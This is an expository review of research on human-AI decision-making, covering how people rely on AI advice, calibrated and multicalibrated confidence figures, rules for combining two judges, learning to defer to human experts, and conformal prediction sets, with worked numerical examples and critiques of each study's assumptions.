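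*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss in a way that avoids this problem. In its model, a person weighs her evidence against the AI's instead of picking one answer. She can give the AI too little weight, which the paper links to reliance loss, or count evidence twice because she and the AI used the same clues, which it links to discrimination loss. But it measures the loss from undertrust as what she would gain by correcting her trust alone, while still double-counting. That gain can be negative, because when a weak AI mostly repeats what she already knows, trusting it too little protects her from double-counting.

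### Three experiments reanalyzed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists the accuracies as 51.1% for people alone, 87.0% for the AI and 74.6% for the two together. In the reanalysis, even the rational decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone, so people had almost no room to improve on the AI.

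The reanalysis also found that people who saw the AI's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as people who saw a heatmap explanation, but a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure, unlike the heatmap, gave people information about how the AI's answers relate to the truth. It is still unclear how one overall figure would help anyone decide which reviews the AI had misjudged.

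Because Δ was small in this experiment, the sizes of the losses are hard to interpret. If Δ were one percentage point, a team 12.4 points below the AI would have a total loss of 13.4. If Δ were half a point, the same team's total loss would be 25.8.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, which left more room for the two together to do better than either alone. In one task, people answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, of which the AI got 13 right. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Every group that had the AI's help did better on average than either people or the AI alone. Explanations didn't significantly raise accuracy, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which Bansal and colleagues interpreted as over-reliance.

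The reanalysis confirms that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, but this reduced their payoff very little. Most of the lost payoff was discrimination loss, because people misjudged which of the AI's answers to accept. Explanations didn't significantly reduce either loss. Helping these people spot the AI's seven wrong answers could therefore have raised their payoff much more than persuading them to trust it less.

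In Riedl and Weidmann's figures for the same data, people answered 58.2% of the logic questions correctly alone and 69.3% with the AI, which was right 65% of the time. Compared with people working alone, those with the AI scored 24.7 percentage points higher on the questions it got right and 14.2 points lower on the ones it got wrong. Taking the AI's answer whenever it was right, and otherwise answering as unaided people did, would have produced a score of 85.5%. People with the AI achieved 21% of the possible improvement from the AI's own 65% to that 85.5%. On two other tasks, judging whether book and beer reviews were positive, people achieved 38% and 36% of the possible improvement over the better of the two alone, which was unaided people for the book reviews and the AI for the beer reviews.

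The 85.5% is itself a hindsight standard, since nobody knows in advance which of the AI's answers are right. The main estimate by Guo and colleagues has a similar problem. They treat the experiment's data as a complete description of the world, and each logic question has one correct answer, so their "rational" decision-maker knows every correct answer, although she can choose only between the person's answer and the AI's. This overfitting makes the benchmark too high and probably exaggerates the discrimination loss.

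Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and present the estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better source for each group, and use held-out data to choose how many groups to form. Discrimination loss was still the main loss, which makes the finding more credible. But the check is weaker if they held out individual answers instead of whole questions, because the same 20 questions would appear in both the held-out data and the rest.

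Twenty questions are also too few to generalize from with much confidence. When Riedl and Weidmann treated them as a sample from a larger pool, the team's advantage over its better member alone was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9. But the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong held up on all three tasks.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. One group saw the AI's prediction from the start, while the other predicted first and could then revise. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between them. According to the reanalysis, the group that predicted first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first may therefore help people follow the AI about as often as they should without helping them see when it is wrong. This result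 needs checking, because an appendix to the reanalysis seems to report the opposite difference in reliance loss.

### What the benchmark needs

The method requires information about what the person would have decided without the AI. The 97% approval rate for coding agents doesn't give a reliance level, because nobody recorded which commands the users would have chosen themselves. Bansal and colleagues also didn't record what assisted participants would have answered alone, so the reanalysis used answers from a separate, unaided group.

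Experimenters can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. But in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) note that many real decisions don't work that way and that people may become anchored to their first answer. Their method needs no first answer and instead compares how many recommendations people follow with how well they choose which ones to follow. If an AI gets 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions right and a person follows 7 of its recommendations, her accuracy can be anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 she follows.

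If she chooses at random which recommendations to follow, her expected accuracy is 58%. If an explanation then persuades her to follow 9 recommendations, still chosen at random, her expected accuracy rises to 66%. An experimenter who measured only accuracy might conclude that the explanation had helped her recognize the AI's errors.

The right amount of reliance also depends on the payoffs. In the example with 100 disagreements, suppose that wrongly rejecting the AI's answer carries a loss of 2 and wrongly accepting it a loss of 1. In an unusual case, following the AI then has an expected loss of 0.6, and overriding it has an expected loss of 0.8. The appropriate reliance level rises from 60% to 100%, although neither the person's accuracy nor the AI's has changed. The level of reliance that is right in an experiment that pays the same for every correct answer may therefore be wrong in a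 hospital.

The benchmark must also use the same information that people have. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between a worker's answer and the AI's based on the worker's stated confidence and how often the AI got that question right over repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, workers followed the AI in 70% of disagreements, while the rule followed it in 92% and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate. The workers couldn't see how often the AI got the question right, so the gap doesn't show that they used their own information badly. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. Because the rule lacked this information, its accuracy isn't an upper limit on how well people can do.

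People can also exceed the benchmark when they can reach an answer that neither they nor the AI would have given alone. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people did better with a chatbot than alone, even on questions that the chatbot usually got wrong by itself. Guo and colleagues allow only a choice between two recommendations, and they acknowledge that this suits a yes-or-no decision better than a numerical estimate, where people can settle on something in between.

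Finally, judging whether people rely on an AI appropriately requires knowing the right answer, and the recorded outcome may only be a substitute for it. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022) argue in *Under-reliance or misalignment?* that such substitutes limit any measurement of appropriate reliance. The arrest predictions have this problem, because some people commit crimes without being arrested. A judge who overrides the AI because she is trying to predict crime rather than arrest could be right about the defendant and still appear to under-rely. When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can measure how often people defer to the AI but not how often they should.

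## When a confidence figure tells people how far to rely

The rational decision-maker in that benchmark knows how often she and the AI are right in each kind of case. Most users have only a sense of how sure they are and, often, a confidence figure that the AI displays with its answer. Designers usually try to calibrate this figure, so that outcomes given 70% happen 70% of the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even with a perfectly calibrated figure, a person who uses it in the obvious way may be unable to make the best decisions.

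Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that people sometimes made better decisions with uncalibrated confidence figures than with calibrated ones, a puzzling result that later research set out to explain.

### What the argument assumes

The argument covers yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes. For example, an editor must decide whether to publish a claim that is either true or false. She first forms her own confidence, h, that the claim is true, at one of a few levels such as low and high. She may draw on information that the AI doesn't have. Then she sees b, the AI's confidence that the claim is true, and decides. A b of 0.4 means that the AI considers the claim more likely to be false than true.

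The next premise is that if she would publish at some h and b, she would also publish if either figure were higher and nothing else had changed. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call such a policy monotone and regard it as part of being rational. For example, a doctor who would treat a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident that treatment will help should also treat when both are 80% confident.

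This standard of rationality differs from the one in the reliance benchmark. A decision-maker who knew all the probabilities would break the rule whenever doing so improved the expected outcome. The claim is only that real people are unlikely to discover such exceptions, because they would have to trust the AI less as it became more confident.

On average, people do seem to behave monotonically. The 2023 paper reanalyzed 15,063 predictions from 471 people, who judged paintings, sarcasm, city photographs and census records with AI advice. The higher the AI's confidence, the more people raised their own, whatever level they started from.

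### A calibrated figure that the editor can't use well

Suppose the editor's claims fall into four groups.

| Editor's confidence | AI's confidence | Share of claims | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| High | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
| Low | 0.6 | 30% | 40% |
| High | 0.6 | 30% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. The claims it rates 0.4 fall into two equally large groups, one true 60% of the time and the other 20%, which average 40%. The claims it rates 0.6 fall into groups that are true 40% and 80% of the time, which average 60%. The editor's confidence is informative too, since claims are true 48% of the time when it is low and 56% when it is high.

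If she knew the table, she would publish in the first and last rows, reject in the middle two, and be right 70% of the time. But that would mean publishing claims in which both she and the AI have low confidence, and rejecting claims in which one of them has high confidence. A monotone editor who publishes in the first row has to publish everything, which is right 52% of the time. Her best monotone policy is to publish only when both confidences are high, which is right 66% of the time. This is four points lower than she could reach by using the table, but still better than following the AI (60%) or her own judgment (54%), so the calibrated figure is useful to her.

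The proof needs only one reversal of this kind. When the AI's confidence is 0.4, the chance that a claim is true falls from 60% to 20% as the editor becomes more confident. If right and wrong decisions count equally, she should publish above 50%, so the best decision changes from "publish" to "reject" as her confidence rises. A monotone policy must publish at least as often when she is more confident as when she is less confident, so it does worse than a policy that breaks this rule there. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez construct infinitely many such cases, but the theorem doesn't show how common they are.

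A reversal does no harm if both chances lie on the same side of the threshold for acting. If publishing a false claim were twice as bad as rejecting a true one, the editor would need a 67% chance of truth to publish. Only the last row meets that threshold, so the editor would publish only in that row, which is a monotone policy. The same AI figures can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another.

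A better AI won't necessarily remove the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that reversals can remain even when b is the exact probability given everything the AI can observe. This is because the person's confidence may reflect something the AI can't observe, and calibration constrains only the average over her levels of confidence.

### Confidence alignment

The missing property is confidence alignment, which holds if the outcome never becomes less likely as the person's confidence, the AI's confidence or both rise:

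P(true | h, b) ≤ P(true | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this "human-alignment", though it has nothing to do with an AI's values. If human-alignment holds exactly, some monotone policy is optimal.

They also bound the loss when it holds only approximately. Suppose no reversal is larger than α, after setting aside at most a share α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Then the best monotone policy loses at most

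α × [u(1,1) − u(0,1) + 1.5 × (u(0,0) − u(1,0))]

compared with the best policy of any kind. Here u(1,1) is the payoff for publishing a true claim, u(0,1) for rejecting a true one, u(0,0) for rejecting a false one and u(1,0) for publishing a false one. With one point for each correct decision and none for a wrong one, the limit is 2.5α.

This limit is loose. The largest reversal in the editor's table is 0.4, so the limit is 2.5 × 0.4, or one point per decision. She can't lose more than that anyway, and her actual loss is 0.04. A small α is reassuring, but people may lose little even when α is large.

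The theorem also doesn't determine which policy a person adopts. An editor who publishes whenever the AI's confidence exceeds 0.1 is following a monotone policy, but she would still publish many false claims even with a perfectly aligned AI. Alignment makes calibrated reliance possible with a simple rule, but she still has to find the right one.

### Correcting the figures with multicalibration

Multicalibration, a technique from algorithmic fairness research, requires a forecast to be calibrated within each of several groups as well as overall. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use the person's confidence levels as the groups. The editor first reports low or high confidence, and the AI then displays a figure that is calibrated for claims at that level. They prove that if the calibration error within each level is at most α/2, the figures are aligned to within α.

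In the example, the AI would replace its 0.4 with 0.6 when the editor's confidence is low and with 0.2 when it is high. Its 0.6 would become 0.4 or 0.8. This removes all the reversals. If the editor publishes whenever the new figure is above 0.5, she is right 70% of the time.

To get the extra four points, though, she has to publish when the figure is 0.6 even if she doubts the claim. The new figure already takes her doubt into account, so if she publishes only claims she also believes, she counts her doubt twice and is back at 66%. With exact multicalibration, the best policy depends only on the AI's figure, so her judgment matters only through what she reports beforehand. The AI could then apply the threshold just as well itself, unless she learns something new after reporting or there are other reasons to want a person in charge.

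One way to correct the AI's confidence figure is to group past decisions by the person's level of confidence, sort each group by the AI's original figure, and divide it into bins of equal size. The AI then displays the share of true outcomes in the relevant bin. Halving the tolerated error α takes at least four times as much data. The rarest level of confidence determines how much data is needed overall, because decisions made at other levels don't help to correct the figure at that level.

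### Four tasks and a card game

The same 2023 reanalysis compared alignment across the four tasks. It measured performance as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen negative one. People with AI advice beat the AI alone only when judging cities, which was also the best-aligned task. That fits the theory, but the other tasks fit it less well. The census task had the worst alignment, yet assisted people nearly matched the AI (79.9% against 80.0%). They fell much further behind on paintings (82.0% against 86.7%), where alignment was far better. The tasks differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution in comparing them.

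A proper test has to vary alignment within one task. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, did this using a card game with 703 participants. The multicalibration step used data from 302 of them, and the other 401 were divided among four groups. Attention checks excluded 61 of the 401, leaving about 340 people for the comparisons.

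In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones. The computer picked a card from the pile at random, and the player guessed its color and said how confident they were that it was red. The AI's confidence then appeared, and the player could revise both answers. Each correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong one lost a point.

The AI was calibrated by construction. Every figure it displayed appeared with two piles, one redder than the figure and one less red by the same amount. For example, 62% might appear once with a pile 77% red and once with a pile 46% red.

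The experimenters changed the alignment by choosing which cards players saw. The first group saw cards biased toward the AI's figure, with too many black cards when the pile was redder than that figure and too many red cards when the pile was less red.

Their confidence in red therefore tended to be low in the piles where red was more likely than the AI's figure implied. A second group saw cards biased the opposite way, and a third saw an unbiased sample. A fourth group saw the same cards as the first, but with multicalibrated AI figures.

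The published paper gives the alignment errors, and its preprint, also by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), adds the calibration errors.

| Cards shown | Largest reversal | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's figure | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased toward the AI's figure | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased toward it, with multicalibrated figures | 0.12 | 0.033 |

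The worst-aligned group had better-calibrated figures than the two well-aligned groups, so calibration can't explain why it did worse.

The researchers counted a guess as right if it matched the majority color of the pile. When a player's first guess was wrong, each of the two well-aligned groups got the final guess right at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group. When the first guess was right, the well-aligned groups got the final guess right 1 or 2 points less often.

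Much of the 15-point gain probably comes from how often the AI contradicted a mistaken player. For example, one pile is 46% red, but the AI's figure is 62%. A player who sees too many red cards guesses red, and the AI also favors red, so nothing prompts a correction. The preprint confirms that the AI and the player disagreed less often in the worst-aligned group. That is a disadvantage of misalignment, but it doesn't show that players in the other groups were better at judging when to follow the AI. The comparison also sorts rounds by the first guess, which the biased cards had already influenced, so the mistaken first guesses in different groups came from different piles.

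Multicalibration is the fairer test of what a designer could do, because it changed only the AI's confidence figures. It raised the rate of right final guesses by 2 points, whether the first guess was wrong or right, but the evidence was strong only when the first guess was right. The correction had to estimate 20 figures, five for each of four confidence levels, and the largest reversal that remained was 0.12. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer bins or more data to help further.

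The loss the theorem describes was almost absent from this game. The preprint calculates the best monotone policy for each group and finds barely any difference between them, while players' actual results differed more. So nearly all of the shortfall came from players not using the best monotone policy, which the theorem doesn't address.

Players' guesses were monotone on average, but 24 rounds were too few to check whether each player's were. The instructions told players that the AI could see the whole pile, but that unknown errors might make its figure wrong. According to the researchers, the AI in effect knew about 13 cards and the player 21. Players who believed the instructions therefore had good reason to rely on the AI more than was warranted.

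### Learning which figures to trust

An editor who doesn't know the table at first might learn it from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) study how long that takes in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*. In each round, the learner sees h and b, decides, and then sees the outcome, which reveals what either decision would have earned. This is called "full feedback".

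Let |H| be the number of levels of confidence the person can have, |B| the number of figures the AI can display, and T the number of decisions. Without alignment, the learner may have to learn about each combination of confidence level and displayed figure separately. The paper proves that for any learning method there is a case in which regret is at least of order √(|H||B|T).

Under perfect alignment, the learner needs only one threshold for the AI's figure at each level of her own confidence, and she acts when the figure is above it. Every past decision at that level helps to evaluate every possible threshold. The paper's algorithm picks the threshold that would have performed best so far. Its regret is at most of order √(|H|T log T), which doesn't depend on how many different figures the AI can give.

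With four confidence levels, 100 possible AI figures and 10,000 decisions, the first expression is 2,000 and the second is about 610. Both omit constant factors, so they show only how the difficulty grows. If the AI displays only ten different figures, the first expression falls to about 630, and the second is only slightly smaller. Another theorem states a bound without |H| when there are few confidence levels, but the last step of its proof still contains a factor of |H|^¼, which is about 1.4 for four levels.

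Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the algorithm on recorded decisions from the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which had perfect alignment. In all four card-game groups and three of the tasks, it found the best policy with less regret than a method that learned each combination separately. The algorithm needs only part of the alignment property. At each level of the person's confidence, the outcome must become more likely as the AI's figure rises. This was roughly true everywhere except in the census task, where the algorithm did not have the same advantage.

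The largest reversal in the census data was 0.67, compared with 0.13 or less in the other three tasks. The 2023 paper reported 0.30 for the same data, using fewer, wider bins. A designer who wants to certify that an AI is aligned would therefore have to state how finely the check divides the two scales.

An algorithm that assumes alignment learns faster, but it can settle permanently on the wrong rule if the assumption is false. It is false in the editor's example because, when her confidence is low, claims become less likely to be true as the AI's figure rises. The threshold algorithm would settle permanently on the 66% policy and make 400 fewer correct decisions in every 10,000 than the best policy. The slower method would eventually reach 70%.

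These results apply to algorithms that replay people's recorded confidence. No person learned during the tests, and the paper presents the algorithm as a way to study how hard the problem is, not as a replacement for the decision-maker. The guarantee does not cover a person who forgets old cases or overreacts to recent ones.

### Confidence that moves

Multicalibration and the learning algorithm both assume that the meaning of "high" confidence doesn't change over time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether an AI's displayed confidence changes people's own confidence. They asked 270 participants to predict whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right in 80% of its cases, and its average confidence was 80.4%. Without it, participants were right about 64%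 of the time.

People's average confidence moved toward the AI's while they worked with it, but their accuracy didn't change. The shift persisted after the AI was gone if people got no feedback on their answers. With feedback, it was smaller, and no longer clearly detectable in the last stage. Li and colleagues call this shift "confidence alignment", which is unrelated to the property in the theorems.

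Drift can make a designer's correction inaccurate even if it was exact at first. Suppose the editor starts reporting high confidence for half of the claims she used to rate low. The AI still displays 0.2 and 0.8 for her "high" claims, but the actual frequencies are now 33% and 67%. If she keeps following the corrected figures, her accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

Displaying an AI's confidence can itself improve people's calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They judged 100 cells, seeing the right answer after each, then 100 more, seeing an AI's prediction after each, and finally a new set on their own. The AI was about 94% accurate. One group saw its original confidence figures, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated figures, mostly near 0% or 100%, and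 a third saw only the AI's classifications.

Only the first group's calibration improved. The average squared gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They became less extreme in general, but they didn't get better than the other groups at telling which cells deserved more doubt. The novices who saw the best-calibrated display learned nothing about calibration, because they were already too certain and the AI nearly always showed near-certainty too.

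If everyone's confidence becomes more cautious by the same rule, the order of the cases and the alignment on the full scale stay the same. A correction with fixed bins can still fail, because a case that used to count as "very high" may now count as "high". Designers would have to keep collecting data and recalculating the figures, and each new display might shift people's confidence again.

### Honest reports and visible outcomes

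The usefulness of the multicalibrated figure depends on how accurately people report their own confidence. An editor in a hurry might enter "low" for every claim. The AI would then display 0.6 whenever its original figure was 0.4, and 0.4 whenever it was 0.6. If she followed these figures, she would be right 40% of the time, worse than chance. Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that noisy reports can undermine both the check for alignment and the correction. Their experiments treat reported confidence as true confidence. In the card game, payment depended only on the final guess, so players had no direct incentive to report their confidence carefully.

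Full feedback is realistic for a trader, who can watch the price of a stock she didn't buy, but not for a lender, who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the lender's threshold is too high, the outcomes of applicants just below it would reveal the mistake, but those applicants never get a loan. The lower bound on regret extends easily to such cases, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps there. They also assume that the AI stays the same. After a model update, a figure of 0.7 may apply to a different set of cases, and thresholds learned from the old model may no longer be right.

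Even when people see the outcomes, they may not learn from them as the algorithm does. The novices in the blood-cell experiment saw the right answer after each of their first 100 judgments. Yet nearly half of their estimates in that phase were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, which is far too extreme for people who were right roughly 70% of the time.

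## Combining two imperfect judges with a guarantee

People often misjudge when to follow an AI, so a designer might let a fixed rule settle disagreements instead. For example, a rule could compare the person's and the AI's probabilities and side with whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that rules of this kind can do worse than both the person and the AI, even when both are perfectly calibrated.

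### What the theorem rules out

The theorem covers yes-or-no questions. Two or more judges, human or machine, each give a calibrated probability that the answer is yes. A judge working alone answers yes when that probability is above 50%. A combination rule is a fixed function that turns the judges' probabilities into one answer. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it gets at least as many answers right as the least accurate judge, whatever the cases are.

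That is a low standard, but they prove that a reliable rule must in effect always follow the same judge. It can depart from that judge only when another judge gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%.

Suppose judges A and B check 45 claims.

| Number of claims | A's probability | B's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.9 | True |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | False |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | False |
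| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | True |

Both judges are calibrated. A gives a probability of 0.9 to 40 claims, of which 36 are true, and 0.2 to five claims, of which one is true. The same counts hold for B. Each judge alone is right on 40 of the 45 claims.

When the judges disagree, the judge at 0.9 is more confident, because 0.9 is farther from 0.5 than 0.2 is. Siding with the more confident judge therefore means accepting all eight disputed claims, all of them false. The rule also rejects the one true claim that both judges doubt, so it gets 36 right, fewer than either judge alone. Calling every claim true would get 37 right. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.55 for each disputed claim, so it also accepts them and gets 36 right.

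A rule that rejects every disputed claim would get 44 right here. But suppose a second batch has 18 true claims, nine at (0.9, 0.2) and nine at (0.2, 0.9), and 37 false claims, 36 at (0.2, 0.2) and one at (0.9, 0.9). The judges are still calibrated, and each gets 45 of the 55 claims right, while the rule gets only 36 right.

So accepting both kinds of disputed claim fails in the first batch, and rejecting both kinds fails in the second. That leaves siding with A every time or with B every time. The full proof constructs a similarly unfavorable batch for any rule that doesn't stick to one judge.

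Calibration doesn't help because it holds only on average. In the editor's example, none of the claims that A puts at 0.9 and B at 0.2 are true in the first batch, while all such claims are true in the second. Both batches also lack confidence alignment. Certainty is an exception because if every claim that A puts at 100% is true, B's opinion can't change that. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest a safe arrangement in which one party decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. The guarantee requires the overriding party to be literally certain, so even a calibrated 99% isn't enough.

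The theorem concerns the number of right answers. Measured by squared error, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse judge. In the first batch, averaging lowers the total squared error from 4.4 to about 3.4, but also lowers the number of right answers from 40 to 36.

The theorem is consistent with people and AI doing well together, but it shows that a rule for combining their judgments needs further information or an assumption about how those judgments are related. One such assumption is that the judges' evidence is independent given whether the claim is true. If half of all claims are also true, the judges' odds multiply, and siding with the more confident judge is the best policy. For example, odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4 combine to 2.25 to 1, or a 69% probability that the claim is true. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee such independence between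 a person and an algorithm. The alternative is to learn the relation from records of both parties' judgments and the outcomes.

Even perfect records help little if both parties make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that when their errors are correlated above a critical level, no way of combining their answers beats the better of the two. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives similar conditions for people and AI to do better together than either does alone, and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

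### Training a router

Learning to defer trains a router on joint records to decide whether the model or a human expert handles each case. In the first batch above, suppose A is the model and B is the expert. B is right about all 40 claims that A puts at 0.9 and wrong about all five that A puts at 0.2. A router that gives B the first 40 and leaves the other five to A gets 44 of 45 right. In the second batch, the best routing is the reverse, and it gets 54 of 55 right. Choosing the right routing requires data on B.

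Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model and the router together. The best rule is to defer whenever the expert's chance of being right about a case is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. Finding it by directly minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard, so they treat "defer" as one more possible answer and minimize a smoother loss:

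−log p(right answer) − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × log p(defer)

Here the p values are weights that add up to 1 across all the answers, including "defer". Suppose an X-ray has a 75% chance of showing pneumonia, and the radiologist is right about such X-rays 85% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the weights are 0.75/1.85 ≈ 0.41 for pneumonia, 0.25/1.85 ≈ 0.14 for no pneumonia and 0.85/1.85 ≈ 0.46 for deferring. Deferring has the largest weight, so the case goes to the radiologist, which is the right choice because 85% is higher than 75%.

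Mozannar and Sontag prove in general that whatever minimizes the smoother loss also makes the fewest errors, a property called consistency. The proof allows the model to be any function, but a real model can represent only some functions and learns from limited data. They also show why joint training matters for a limited model. If the expert is perfect on one of two groups of cases, a model trained alone may compromise between the groups and do badly on both, when it should concentrate on the group the expert can't handle. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds losses with guarantees for limited classes of models.

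The guarantee is for whoever runs the system and covers average accuracy. It does not cover whether the expert relies on the machine appropriately, because the expert no longer decides when to rely on it. To train the router, the designer needs past cases with both the right answer and the expert's answer.

Those records go out of date if the expert's performance changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. If the radiologist in the example falls from 85% to 70%, the model, at 75%, should take over, but a router trained on her average performance won't adjust for the drop.

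Mou and colleagues let the expert's chance of being right vary over time, and train a neural network to infer it from the expert's recent results. Their method beat standard learning to defer on images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts were simulated, though some followed accuracy curves from real annotators. In practice, the system observes the expert's accuracy only on cases it defers, so if it stops deferring because she is tired, it gets no evidence that she has recovered. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a related problem, where the available experts and their reliability change from round to round.

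### Limiting the person's options

A prediction set is a short list of answers that probably includes the right one. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022), by Eleni Straitouri and colleagues, describes a system that makes the expert choose from such a list. She doesn't have to judge when to trust the AI, because she can't ignore the list or leave the final choice to the AI.

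The lists come from a technique called conformal prediction. The designer records how much probability the model gave the right answer in past cases where that answer is known. Suppose this probability was at least 20% in 90 of 99 past cases. A list of every answer with a probability of 20% or more will then include the right one at least 90% of the time on average, provided new cases resemble the old ones. If four diagnoses have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, the doctor chooses between the first two.

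A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to omit the right answer. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time without a list. With lists that contain the right answer 95% of the time, she picks it in 80% of those cases, so she is right 76% of the time overall. Shorter lists contain it only 80% of the time, and she picks it in 90% of those cases, so she is right 72% of the time. The conformal guarantee covers only how often the list contains the right answer, so the designer also needs data on how people choose from lists to find the best length.

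*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) reduces the data needed by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. One observed choice then provides information about several list lengths. This monotonicity assumption is plausible, but it could fail if removing an option makes a wrong answer look more attractive.

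There is evidence for requiring people to choose from the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a large experiment in which people who could ignore the list did worse than people who had to choose from it. They got some cases right when the list lacked the right answer, but more often they got a case wrong when the right answer was on the list.

Theory also doesn't determine the best way for a person to use an optional list, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues. A list with 90% coverage doesn't show how likely each answer is, or whether the current case is one of the hard ones in which the list often omits the correct answer.

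*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a series of decisions. In the study, 1,600 people played a game in which they fought wildfires by choosing which burning tile to treat next. An AI scored the tiles from 0 to 1, and players could choose only tiles whose score was within a margin ε of the best, after a small random boost. Players could choose any burning tile when the margin was 1 and had almost no choice when it was near 0. With the best margin, they scored about 30% more than people playing alone and over 2% more than the AI alone. The gain over the AI is impressive because the AI was already far better than unaided people.

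Straitouri and colleagues developed an algorithm to find the best margin. It tests margins on real players, discards ranges that do clearly worse and searches the remaining ones more finely. They prove a limit on how far the chosen margin's expected score can fall below the best margin's. The proof relies on scores changing smoothly with the margin, but it establishes only very weak smoothness. With the discount factor used for the results (0.99 per step), margins only about 0.013 apart could still differ in score by the largest possible amount, even if the random boost is as large as the whole scale. The search therefore depends on scores in the game changing much more smoothly than the proof guarantees.

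This guarantee covers the average score of a population of players who play the same way from game to game. If players improve with practice, they may do better with a wider margin, and the designer has to search again. The average also hides cases where a player sees that an excluded tile is the right one but can't choose it.

### Letting the person propose answers first

The person can also help build the list. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person proposes possible answers and an AI adds or removes some. The designer limits how often the AI removes a correct answer the person proposed, and how often it fails to add one the person missed. The best solution applies two thresholds to the model's probability, one for answers the person proposed and one for all others.

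*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a conversation in which the person may react to each of the AI's lists. Its algorithm adjusts the two thresholds after every problem, once the right answer is known. If the target for wrongly removed answers is 5%, each such error makes the AI less likely to remove the person's answers, and each problem without one makes it slightly more likely to. After enough of these errors, the AI stops removing any of the person's answers, so the errors can't keep accumulating.

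With T problems and a step size η for the adjustments, the error rate is at most the target plus (1 + η)/(ηT). If η is 0.1 and the target is 5%, the bound is 16% after 100 problems and 6.1% after 1,000. The theorem assumes nothing about how the person behaves, so it still holds if she gets tired or stops listening, or if somebody else takes over.

However, the guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In the single-round version, the AI can remove the right answer in up to 5% of the cases in which the person had it. In the conversational version, the limit is 5% of all problems, so if someone has the right answer in only one problem in ten, the AI could remove it in half of those and still meet the target. The guarantee also covers only the AI's list, not the person's final answer.

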